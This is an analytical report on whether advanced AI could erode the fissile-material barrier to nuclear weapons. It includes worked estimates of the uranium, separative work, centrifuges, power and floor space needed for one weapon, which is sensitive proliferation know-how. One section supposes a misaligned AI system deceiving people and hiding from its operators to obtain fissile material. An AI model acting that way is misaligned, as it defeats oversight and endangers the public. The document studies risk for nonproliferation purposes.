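# Advanced AI, automated industry and the fissile material barrier to nuclear weapons

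## The material barrier and what AI would have to change

Every nuclear weapon contains fissile material, which is material that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice, this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so anyone who wants a bomb has to make the material or steal it, and making it has usually been the slowest and most conspicuous part of a weapons programme. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), lack of weapon-usable material is the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The "material barrier" is the difficulty, cost and visibility of producing fissile material.

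More than eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons. This is partly because many governments that could build them have chosen not to, and partly because fissile material is hard to produce. Advanced AI might weaken this material barrier. If machines could do the engineering, run the project and eventually build and operate the plant, a government, a company or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes might be able to produce fissile material cheaply and conceal the work easily. But production might also stay hard, because a plant would still need uranium and a great deal of machinery, and other people would be looking for it.

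### Two routes to a bomb's worth of material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that weapons depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically to 3.5 to 5% for power reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons. Uranium at 20% or above is classed as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that any HEU could be used in a weapon given enough material and skill. Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes have almost the same chemistry and weight, so each machine changes the balance only slightly and a plant must repeat the step many times. The dominant machine today is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium in gas form very fast. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units.

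The plutonium route starts in a reactor. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but it builds up in reactor fuel as neutrons strike the uranium. The operator can then separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Scott Kemp said in a lecture at MIT in the fall of 2025 that getting a small dedicated reactor running takes five to ten years. He also said that newer programmes have come to prefer enrichment, and that Iraq, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and North Korea all shifted towards it. Most of the argument about AI and the material barrier therefore concerns uranium enrichment.

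Someone who stole fissile material would not have to produce it. The Union of Concerned Scientists put world stocks in 2024 at 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says a bomb cannot be ruled out at 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. Each state guards its own stocks, which is a separate problem from any effect AI might have on production, but theft could defeat the barrier even if production did not become cheap.

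### Why inspectors watch production

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain why efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focus on monitoring fissile material. Enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, observable infrastructure, whereas final assembly can happen in a small laboratory, or in several scattered ones, where outsiders have little to see. Production therefore came to serve as both a constraint and a warning sign. If it ever became as easy to hide as assembly, no later step would provide a comparable constraint or warning.

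*Breaking down the jargon* (Hickey, 2021) points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to build weapons but does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. A state may lawfully own a plant that could make weapons material, provided it declares the plant and uses it peacefully. Finding an enrichment plant therefore proves little on its own. The alarming discoveries are an undeclared plant, which the state was obliged to report and did not, or material missing from a declared one.

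The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog in Vienna, looks for both through safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material, and inspectors use visits, seals, cameras and operating records to check that none is missing. This works well for declared sites, but in Iraq a large secret programme went mostly unnoticed until 1991. That failure and trouble in North Korea soon afterwards led to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state may sign. *Additional Protocol* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the protocol's purpose as giving the agency wider access to information and places, so that it can provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

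Safeguards coverage is broad but has gaps. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even with both in place, the agency needs time to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency had reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still working towards it for 63. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would provide less access than the protocol. It would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

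Iran shows how far nuclear safeguards depend on access. Tehran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israeli and American bombing began that day, and they have not seen the plant since. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted a confidential report of November 2026 in which the IAEA admitted that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported the same day that the agency has also been unable to verify Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium since the strikes. War and a refusal of access were enough to cause this without advanced technology, so any claim that AI would make plants harder to find has to take into account that inspectors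 can already lose track of one.

The IAEA's planning method helps show where AI might weaken the material barrier. For each state, the agency works out the possible paths to weapons material and classifies the time each would take as two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Shorter paths get more inspection. To estimate the time for an undeclared plant, the IAEA and outside experts defined a model facility and listed the industrial base, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run it. AI and automated industry might supply these inputs. A country in the slowest group because it lacks trained engineers or good workshops might not belong there for long.

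### What AI might supply

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four published definitions of "transformative AI" and found all of them ambiguous. The most useful one for this subject goes back to Holden Karnofsky in 2016 and compares the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Following that comparison, transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, including by automating research and physical work. Allison and Herzog also use the phrase to name a scenario in their formal model, but there it means progress so rapid that it removes key constraints on proliferation. Their definition assumes an answer to the question of whether an industrial revolution would in fact remove those constraints, which still has to be investigated.

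AI could help a weapons programme by supplying expertise, managing the project, or doing the physical work, and people often conflate the three.

Expertise means answering technical questions, doing calculations and finding out why something failed. Allison and Herzog give it the most weight. They argue that language models may soon stand in for the skilled staff a programme has traditionally needed, and may even pass on some tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and rarely write down in full. They also point to the pace of change. In 2023 language models did about as well as undergraduates on certain standardised tests. By 2025 newer models showed competence in specialised scientific and engineering skills that had seemed limited to human experts, though often in narrow areas and less reliably than a human researcher.

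Management may matter more. Somebody has to sequence the work, spot bottlenecks, and keep hundreds of tasks consistent with each other over years. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that states will find it easy to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, because complexity and weak institutions often slowed earlier ones. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is so widespread that a state will already have people who know how to use it. It is plausible that a state will have people who can use a chatbot, but less clear that it will have people who can use AI to run an industrial project.

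Physical work includes making parts, putting up buildings, and running and repairing a plant. To mine ore or fix a pump, a model that can solve a physics problem still needs robots and automated factories, or people willing to act on its instructions. Better answers to technical questions are, by themselves, little evidence that the ability to do physical work is improving as quickly.

### Four tests

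There are broadly three positions on the material barrier. Kemp argues that it is already weak for states. He estimates that developing a workable centrifuge takes about two years on average, and he lists programmes that stayed hidden for decades. Allison and Herzog think AI could remove much of what is left of the barrier, although they think detection probably still has the advantage today. Others expect physical limits and countermeasures to hold, because intelligence cannot replace uranium, machinery and electricity, and because inspectors can use AI too.

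People who hold these views are often talking about different parts of the barrier, and it helps to take the parts one at a time:

1. Does production become cheap? This covers the cost of developing the machines, building enough of them and running them for long enough. A design is only the start, and a saving on design counts for little if most of the money goes on the plant.
2. Does feed become available? Feed is the uranium that goes into an enrichment plant. Automation might make poor sources worth using, but it cannot reduce the amount of uranium-235 that has to end up in the product.
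3. Does production stay hidden? The relevant plant is one that inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies do not find before it has made enough material for a weapon. A smaller plant may be harder to see. Better detection pushes the other way.
4. Does it need few people? Staff cost money, but they also talk, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. Kemp remarks that secret programmes tend to come out through tapped phones and the like, and seldom through technical detection of the plant. If so, a programme with hardly any people in it would lose one of its main points of exposure.

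Passing one of the four tests does not mean passing the others. A fully automated plant could need almost no staff and still draw attention through its uranium purchases, and cheap machines are no help to someone who has no feed material. Not every programme needs to pass all four tests, and which ones matter depends a good deal on who is trying.

### States, firms and misaligned systems

States start with the most resources, including territory, tax revenue, police to keep outsiders away, and in many cases uranium of their own or a lawful way to buy it. The treaty also allows them to enrich openly. Allison and Herzog borrow the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that build up a civilian capability and put off the decision about weapons (hedging), those that work in secret (hiding), and those that race openly for a bomb (sprinting). The secrecy test hardly matters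 at first for a hedging state, and cheaper production would help it even if satellites were watching. A hiding state needs secrecy above all. States have most often been short of skill and organisation, which is why AI expertise could make more difference to a poor state than to a rich one.

A firm may have capital, factories, engineers and, if it is a leading AI or robotics company, better automation than most governments, but it has no sovereignty. Safeguards agreements bind states, and a state must report the nuclear activities of companies on its soil, so a firm with a secret plant would have to hide it from its own government as well as from the IAEA. It would also have to explain to regulators and suppliers why it wanted uranium. Cost would probably be its smallest problem. For these purposes, a firm working with its government's approval belongs in the same category as the state.

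A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would start with technical knowledge, speed and perhaps many copies of itself working at once. It would have no land, uranium, legal standing or body. To get physical work done, it would have to pay, persuade or deceive people, or use machines it controlled, while hiding the effort from its own operators. In today's economy, it would therefore be far less able than even a poor state to obtain fissile material. That gap would be much smaller if robots already did most of the mining, building and manufacturing, so the system's chances depend almost entirely on how far physical work has been automated and who controls the machines.

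## What physics requires for one weapon's worth of material

An enrichment plant has to do a certain amount of separation on a certain amount of uranium, however much of the labour is automated. Two balance equations and one formula give both amounts, and simple division then gives the number of centrifuges, the electricity and the floor space. Estimates for this part of the material barrier therefore depend least on guesswork.

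The usual target is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. This figure is a planning convention that people often misread. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it allows for unavoidable processing losses and is neither the minimum for a bomb nor a critical mass (the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction). The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore adds that halving the IAEA's plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is short of money, so the figure has become political as well as technical. If a weapon needed half as much material, every result below would halve except the machines' own output.

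### The formula and a worked example

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium and puts out two. The enriched stream is the product and the depleted one is the tails. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, sets out the balance:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails (W for waste). Each x is the fraction of that stream that is uranium-235. The first line means that no uranium disappears inside the plant, and the second means the same for uranium-235 alone. Together they give the feed needed for a chosen amount of product:

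F = P·(x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

The effort of separation needs one more formula. Physicists assign each stream a "value" per kilogram, which depends only on its mix of isotopes:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, without limit as it approaches complete purity. Nearly pure uranium-238 therefore has a high value in this sense, although nobody would pay much for it. Separative work is the total value coming out of the plant minus the value going in:

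S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Separative work is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). The measure is useful because, as MIT explains, separative work is proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal plant, and so to the energy and capital that enrichment requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant's capacity to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a little way or a little water much further. Similarly, the same machines can make a large amount of reactor fuel or a small amount of weapons material.

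With natural uranium at 0.711% uranium-235, a product at 90% and tails at 0.3%, the feed formula gives 218 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of product. The three streams for one significant quantity are as follows.

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
| Tails | 6,035 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed | 6,062 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 29,517 |

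Adding the first two entries in the last column and subtracting the third gives 5,360 SWU, or roughly 5,400. The feed is about 6 tonnes and contains 43 kg of uranium-235, which matches the 25 kg in the product plus the 18 kg left in the tails. About two-fifths of the uranium-235 is therefore discarded.

These are small quantities for the nuclear industry. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a standard shipping cylinder holds 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium, so the feed for one weapon would fit in one cylinder. A year's fuel for a typical large power reactor takes about 140,000 SWU, enough for 26 significant quantities. World enrichment capacity was about 61.5 million SWU a year in 2022, more than ten thousand times what one weapon needs. Kemp estimates that a full-size commercial plant, the kind that supplies about 40 reactors, could produce enough material for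 800 bombs a year.

### Why published figures differ

Published estimates for a single weapon range from about 5,000 to 6,400 SWU. The physics is not in dispute, and most of the spread comes from the choice of tails. An operator who leaves less uranium-235 in the waste needs less feed but more separative work. For the same 27.8 kg of product, the formula gives:

| Uranium-235 left in tails | Separative work (SWU) | Natural uranium (tonnes) |
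|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4,700 | 8.0 |
| 0.3% | 5,400 | 6.1 |
| 0.2% | 6,300 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 8,100 | 4.1 |

The Federation of American Scientists estimated 6,400 SWU. The formula gives almost exactly that with tails of 0.2% and natural uranium rounded down to 0.7%. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, estimated about 5,000 SWU for about 27 kg, which is consistent with tails a little above 0.3%. The World Nuclear Association estimates that a tonne of natural uranium could yield 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material, compared with 4.6 kg in the worked example. Tails of about 0.2% again account for the difference.

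Some analysts also start from a different amount of product. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* counts 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon. Because that figure is the total mass of uranium, it requires a tenth less feed and enrichment work than 25 kg of uranium-235 would.

Such choices can change an estimate of a real arsenal. In June 2026 North Korea's leader visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, an organisation that studies treaty verification, that the country's plants can now do 90,900 SWU a year and produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade HEU. That is about 240 SWU per kilogram, against 193 in the worked example. VERTIC may have assumed very low tails or allowed for losses. Its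 estimate of 375 kg is 13 significant quantities a year, while the same capacity would produce 17 at the worked example's rate.

The starting material makes a bigger difference than any of this. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that a weapon's worth takes 1,328 SWU if the plant starts with uranium already enriched to 3.5% for reactor fuel and accepts tails of 1%. That is about a fifth of its figure for natural uranium. Most of the work lies in the first few per cent of enrichment, because the plant has to process nearly all of the unwanted uranium-238 at that stage. A country with a stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the separation, so AI has less to add.

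### From separative work to machines

The number of centrifuges needed to finish in one year is the total separative work divided by one machine's annual output. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) puts that output at about 0.8 SWU for Iran's first model and 4 to 5 for its improved successors. European commercial machines produce 40 to 100 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association, and a very large American type about 350.

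| Class of machine | SWU per machine per year | Machines needed for 5,400 SWU in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Early | about 1 | about 5,400 |
| Improved | about 5 | about 1,100 |
| Modern European commercial | 40 to 100 | 54 to 135 |
| Large American type | about 350 | about 15 |

The bottom row is notional, because a plant has to pass uranium through many steps and fifteen machines are too few to arrange efficiently. The top row can be checked against published work. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, from the Wisconsin Project, an arms control research group, estimated that Iran would need 6.8 months with 9,000 early machines, 10 months with 6,104, or a year with 5,060. Each combination works out to between 5,000 and 5,100 machine-years, close to the 5,000 SWU that the Washington Institute used and a little below the worked example.

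A one-year schedule is convenient for comparison, but physics doesn't require it. About 540 early machines could do the same job in ten years, if they lasted that long and the programme could wait.

A centrifuge's actual output is less certain than the formula. When the United States revealed Iran's hidden plant near Qom in 2009, the Federation of American Scientists used a figure of about 0.5 SWU a year for each early centrifuge. The Washington Institute later gave 0.75 to 1 SWU for the same model in operation. At 0.5 SWU, producing enough material for one weapon a year would take almost 11,000 centrifuges, twice the number in the table. For the newer models, Iran Watch warns that the upper estimates rest on claims by Iranian officials, who may have used a different unit that inflates the result by almost half.

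Even so, the quality of centrifuges matters more than their number. Just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, early machines made up about 40% of the centrifuges that Iran was known to be running but supplied only about a tenth of the enrichment capacity, based on the number of each model and Iran Watch's output figures.

Kemp's best-known comparison also depends on the class of machine. In his MIT lecture, Kemp said that roughly 2,500 centrifuges can now make enough material for 20 weapons a year. At 5,400 SWU per weapon, each machine would have to produce about 43 SWU a year, which is what a modern commercial centrifuge produces. The required output would be lower if each weapon used less than a significant quantity. A newcomer with the same number of early machines would get less than half a weapon's worth of material a year.

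### Electricity and floor space

The World Nuclear Association reports that modern centrifuge plants use about 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a small fraction of what the older diffusion method needed. At that rate, 5,400 SWU would take 216,000 to 270,000 kilowatt-hours. Spread over a year, that is an average of 25 to 31 kilowatts, roughly what twenty American homes use. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one weapon would cost at most about $27,000.

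A first plant with early machines would probably be less efficient than a commercial one, but even if it used ten times as much power per SWU, it would draw only about 300 kilowatts. Kemp (2014) reached a similar conclusion about 1960s centrifuges in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, writing that a plant making one bomb's worth a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator (quoted by the political scientist Milan in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

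For the 20-weapon plant with 2,500 machines, Kemp gives a floor area of about 25,000 square feet, the size of a high-school gymnasium, and compares its electricity use to that of an office building of the same size. At the same ten square feet per machine, a plant for one weapon a year would take about 11,000 square feet with improved machines and 54,000 with early ones. These figures are rough, since machines differ in size and a plant needs other rooms. At the commercial rate, 20 weapons' worth would take 500 to 600 kilowatts, which is probably much more than an ordinary office of that size uses, but an industrial building could draw that much without seeming unusual.

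So neither power nor space limits a centrifuge plant. Many warehouses are big enough even for a plant that uses early machines, and the electricity bill is trivial for anyone who can afford the centrifuges. An AI system that halved the centrifuges' power consumption would save a one-weapon programme about 15 kilowatts, which would hardly affect its chances of success.

### The plutonium route

Heat is a much harder constraint for plutonium. In *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*, Milan quotes a rule of thumb from the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak that a reactor running on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Eight kilograms therefore takes 8,000 megawatt-days, or 22 megawatts of heat around the clock for a year, and some 25 megawatts once the operator allows for shutdowns. The historical record roughly fits the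 rule. The first reactor at Hanford, the American wartime site, ran at 250 megawatts and made about 100 kg a year, where the rule predicts 91 kg. The first Soviet production reactor did slightly worse, making up to 130 to 140 grams a day while running at 140 to 190 megawatts, depending on the season, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*. Automation cannot remove this heat, because the neutrons that make plutonium come from splitting atoms, which releases heat. Robots could build the reactor faster or handle its radioactive fuel, but the plant would still have to get rid of about 25 megawatts of heat, some 900 times the electrical power of the centrifuge plant, and satellites can look for that heat.

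### What better machines could change

Physics fixes the separative work needed to enrich uranium for a given feed, product and tails, whether a person or an AI system runs the plant. It also sets a minimum for the feed. A plant that left no uranium-235 in its tails would still need 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to collect 25 kg of the isotope. No real plant could reach that minimum, because the separative work rises without limit as the uranium-235 left in the tails approaches zero.

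Between that floor and the 6 tonnes of the worked example, more enrichment work can partly replace uranium. Lowering the tails from 0.3% to 0.1% cuts the uranium feed by a third but raises the enrichment work by half. Plants already do this where enrichment capacity is plentiful; Russian plants normally run at 0.1%, according to the World Nuclear Association. If AI and automated factories made centrifuges very cheap, a programme short of uranium could do the same and make about 50% more weapons from its supply. After that, even cheaper centrifuges would save almost no more uranium, and the programme would have to find more feed to make more weapons.

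AI could make the most difference to the number of machines, either by reducing how many are needed or by making it easier to build many. Better design would reduce the number needed. Moving from 1 SWU per machine to 5 removes about 4,300 machines from a one-year programme, while a further tenfold improvement, to 50 SWU, removes only about 970 more. The early gains therefore help a beginner most, and several countries have already made them without AI. AI could also make it easier to build more machines of the same design. A factory that could turn out 5,400 mediocre centrifuges at little cost would provide as much separation capacity as one that could make a hundred excellent ones. The mediocre machines would need more parts, space and maintenance, but this is physically possible. Whether production becomes cheap would then depend mainly on manufacturing, and progress in centrifuge theory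 could matter much less.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

All the machine counts above assume that centrifuges run all year at their stated output. Japan's experience shows how wrong that assumption can be. Kemp says that Japanese engineers built a large capacity, but almost all of it eventually broke because they had not learned how to make the machines last. The replacement programme has been slow. The World Nuclear Association lists a planned capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year at the Rokkasho plant, of which Japan had installed about 75,000 SWU of the newer machinery. At their stated output, the installed machines could produce 14 significant quantities a year, compared with about 280 for the full planned capacity. Japan had these problems despite being a rich country with excellent manufacturers and working in the open. The Institute for Science and International Security allows for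 breakage and other system limits when it estimates how quickly Iran could make a bomb's worth of material, but those allowances come from observing a particular programme and do not follow from the formula.

The one-year schedule also starts when the finished plant begins operating, so it omits everything before that, including the time to develop a machine, set up its production and learn to run thousands of them together. Development can take much longer than Kemp's two-year average. An Australian team that never had more than six people and began with no experience in the field took about six years. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News about his 2014 study, Kemp said that the hard part that remains is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. An AI system might shorten the learning or supply some of the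 management, but the SWU requirement is the same for a fast programme and a slow one, so it can't be used to estimate how much time AI would save.

A building's small size and low power use also don't establish how likely it is to stay hidden. They remove some clues, but informants, intercepted calls or purchases could still expose it. But Kemp says Libya's programme went undetected for 16 years even though American intelligence was already watching people connected with it.

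## How enrichment became cheaper, from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes the same amount of separative work today as it did in 1945, but that work costs far less. During the Second World War the United States built a gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. In a 2014 passage that Milan quotes, Kemp wrote that the plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, enclosed 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp contrasted it with a centrifuge plant the size of a cafeteria, which took only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians to build. He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

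This comparison is imperfect because Oak Ridge was a rushed first attempt that had to supply an arsenal, while the small plant would make one bomb a year by a method that others had already worked out. The biggest change was that smaller plants became worth building. Bigger diffusion plants produced each SWU much more cheaply. Rothwell (2009) argues in *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* that these economies of scale kept countries without nuclear weapons from even considering enrichment, and that centrifuges later let newcomers compete with much smaller plants.

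Centrifuges also use far less electricity, about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU compared with 2,400 to 2,500 for diffusion, a fiftyfold drop according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. At the diffusion rate, the 5,400 SWU for one weapon would take about 13 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.5 megawatts around the clock for a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $1.3 million. Most governments could afford that much electricity, but the diffusion rate comes from enormous plants that few could have afforded.

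### What buyers have paid

Customers of a commercial plant usually supply their own uranium and pay by the SWU, which leaves a record of prices. The record begins around 1970 with $32 per SWU, the price the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed to charge for the decade to 1980. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed that proposal. The figures for the 1980s come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Uranium Enrichment* (1983) and testimony by Bodde (1985), one of its assistant directors. The *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the average price American reactor owners have paid each year since 2006. The last column below adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices.

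| Year | Price | Dollars per SWU at the time | Approximate 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | US government, proposed (diffusion) | 32 | 270 |
| 1983 | US government (diffusion) | 140 | 450 |
| 1985 | US government (diffusion) | 135 | 400 |
| 1985 | Eurodif, a French-based supplier (diffusion) | 115 | 340 |
| 1985 | Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company (centrifuges) | 90 | 270 |
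| 2006 | Average paid by US reactor owners | 107 | 170 |
| 2013 | Average paid by US reactor owners | 142 | 200 |
| 2020 | Average paid by US reactor owners | 100 | 120 |
| 2024 | Average paid by US reactor owners | 98 | 100 |
| 2025 | Average paid by US reactor owners | 109 | 109 |

After inflation, the price of enrichment fell by about three-quarters between 1983 and 2025. Before that it had risen by about two-thirds, even though the government had not changed its method, gaseous diffusion. Electricity made up some 85% of the cost of diffusion, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and it became much more expensive in the 1970s. About $40 of the $140 price in 1983 also paid for research, overheads and the construction of a centrifuge plant that had not yet produced anything.

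Gluts have also lowered the price. GAO's *Information on DOE's Costing and Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* (1984) describes utilities that had ordered more enrichment than they needed and were reselling it for as little as $90 per SWU, while the government charged $139 to $150. After the 2011 Fukushima accident reduced demand, Nuclear Engineering International reported a price of $52 and explained that in a glut the price falls towards the cost of running existing plants. The average price American reactor owners paid never fell below $97, probably because many had signed contracts years earlier.

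A price can also stay well above cost. Rothwell thinks that governments' efforts to keep newcomers out allowed four firms to dominate the market and kept prices higher than they needed to be. Acton writes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the most expensive supplier sets the price. So while diffusion plants stayed open, centrifuge owners could have cut their costs a great deal and kept most of the saving as profit. Past prices are therefore a loose guide to producers' costs.

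### Where the saving came from

The US Department of Energy estimated enrichment costs in 1985, when it was choosing a successor to gaseous diffusion. Bodde presented the estimates to Congress.

| Cost per SWU, 1986 dollars | Existing diffusion plants | Advanced centrifuges | Lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.9 | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Electricity | 50 to 60 | included below | included below |
| Other operating costs | 7 to 8.3 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
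| Total | 57.9 to 69.2 | 47.3 | 39.3 |

The Congressional Budget Office expected centrifuges to use only 5% as much electricity as diffusion, but it estimated that they would reduce the total cost by only 18 to 32%, because most of the money saved on electricity would be spent on building and maintaining the centrifuges. Actual prices fit this fairly well, since Urenco charged a third less than the US government in the same year. Someone starting from nothing would have saved more by choosing centrifuges, because the government had already built its diffusion plants and the table includes almost none of their construction cost.

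Switching to centrifuges therefore lowered the price less than the fiftyfold drop in electricity use suggests. Better centrifuges and larger-scale production probably lowered it more, over a longer time. In the early 1980s the Department of Energy expected its fourth centrifuge model to produce 50% more than its third, and thought a fifth might produce twice as much as the fourth. Russia is now developing a tenth generation, according to World Energy. Combs (2021), who owns the nuclear fuel consultancy UxC, credits better centrifuges and stronger competition with lowering costs and driving diffusion out of the market. Urenco's 1985 price is about $270 in today's money, so the 2025 average of $109 is 60% lower, a fall of a little over 2% a year over forty years. Some of that fall must come from competition and changes in demand rather than technical progress.

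Scale still matters with centrifuges, but less than it did with diffusion. Nuclear Engineering International describes centrifuge capacity as modular, so an owner can add to a plant fairly easily if the factory that makes the machines can keep up. Still, an Arms Control Association analysis estimated that supplying one large reactor from a small national plant would cost roughly $15 million a year more than buying enrichment on the market, with wide uncertainty. Such a reactor needs 140,000 SWU a year, so the extra cost is a little over $100 per SWU, about as much as American reactor owners now pay for the enrichment itself.

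Cheaper labour, which AI might supply, can't have driven the move away from diffusion. Wages were only part of the $7 to $8.30 of other operating costs, so even a diffusion plant with no staff would have saved little. Design, which AI might also supply, clearly mattered, because engineers had to invent the centrifuge and then improve it, but none of these cost figures isolates how much their work saved.

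At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity now accounts for about $5 of the $109 price. Nearly all the rest pays for machines, buildings, staff, borrowing and profit. Automation could in principle reduce several of these, but the past fall in price is weak evidence that it would, because most of the savings from the switch to centrifuges came from using less electricity.

Kemp's account of newcomers offers a closer parallel to AI. In a passage that Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes, Kemp wrote that the technologies for making nuclear weapons had "remained static" while states' own capabilities had steadily grown. The basic 1960s centrifuge stayed much the same, but more countries acquired the engineers and workshops to build it. Kemp also pointed to wider access to information and to better tools for design and manufacturing. An AI system that gave technical advice would continue that trend.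 However, Kemp's evidence shows only that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with modest resources, not how much each improvement in tools or information reduced the resources they needed.

### Lasers as the next step

Laser enrichment would be a second change of method. It uses light tuned to affect only one isotope, and engineers have been trying to make it profitable since the 1970s. In 1983 the Congressional Budget Office reported estimates of $20 to $30 per SWU for lasers, compared with $20 to $80 for centrifuges. Two years later the Department of Energy chose lasers and abandoned its centrifuge plant, after spending $2.3 billion on it.

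Laser enrichment had been forecast to be cheaper than centrifuges, but the laser programme never produced fuel commercially. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a company that had taken over the government's enrichment business, abandoned it in 1999. By then, Acton writes, it had lasted 27 years and cost more than $2 billion. The 1983 forecast for centrifuges was more accurate. Its range is equivalent to about $65 to $260 today, which includes the current market price.

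USEC was already working with an Australian company, Silex Systems, on a different laser process called SILEX. In 2003 USEC decided that this process was also too expensive to commercialise. General Electric acquired the rights in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi obtained an American licence for a plant in 2012, but the plant never opened.

SILEX has another chance at commercial use, because on 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), the licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, and the plant would re-enrich depleted uranium that the government stores at the site. The company has completed a large-scale demonstration but is still scaling up the technology and has not made a final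 investment decision. Mercer's *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (2026) puts the cost at $1.76 billion and the target for first production at 2030.

If that sum pays for the full licensed capacity, it comes to about $290 per SWU of annual capacity. Power Magazine gave an unofficial cost of $3 billion for Urenco's centrifuge plant in New Mexico, which at its planned capacity of 5.7 million SWU a year comes to about $530 per SWU. By these estimates, lasers again look cheaper. The laser estimate is more credible than those of the 1980s because this time there has been a large demonstration, but nobody has yet run a laser enrichment plant commercially.

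Faster research might help laser enrichment more than centrifuges, because lasers have spent half a century in development while a usable centrifuge design has existed since the 1960s. Success would also create a proliferation problem. The GE Hitachi joint venture had advertised that a SILEX plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, and Acton asks whether a secret one would therefore be harder to detect. The NRC left that question to the rest of the government when it considered the 2012 licence. According to Acton, GE Hitachi was the only body with detailed knowledge of the process that tried to analyse the risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

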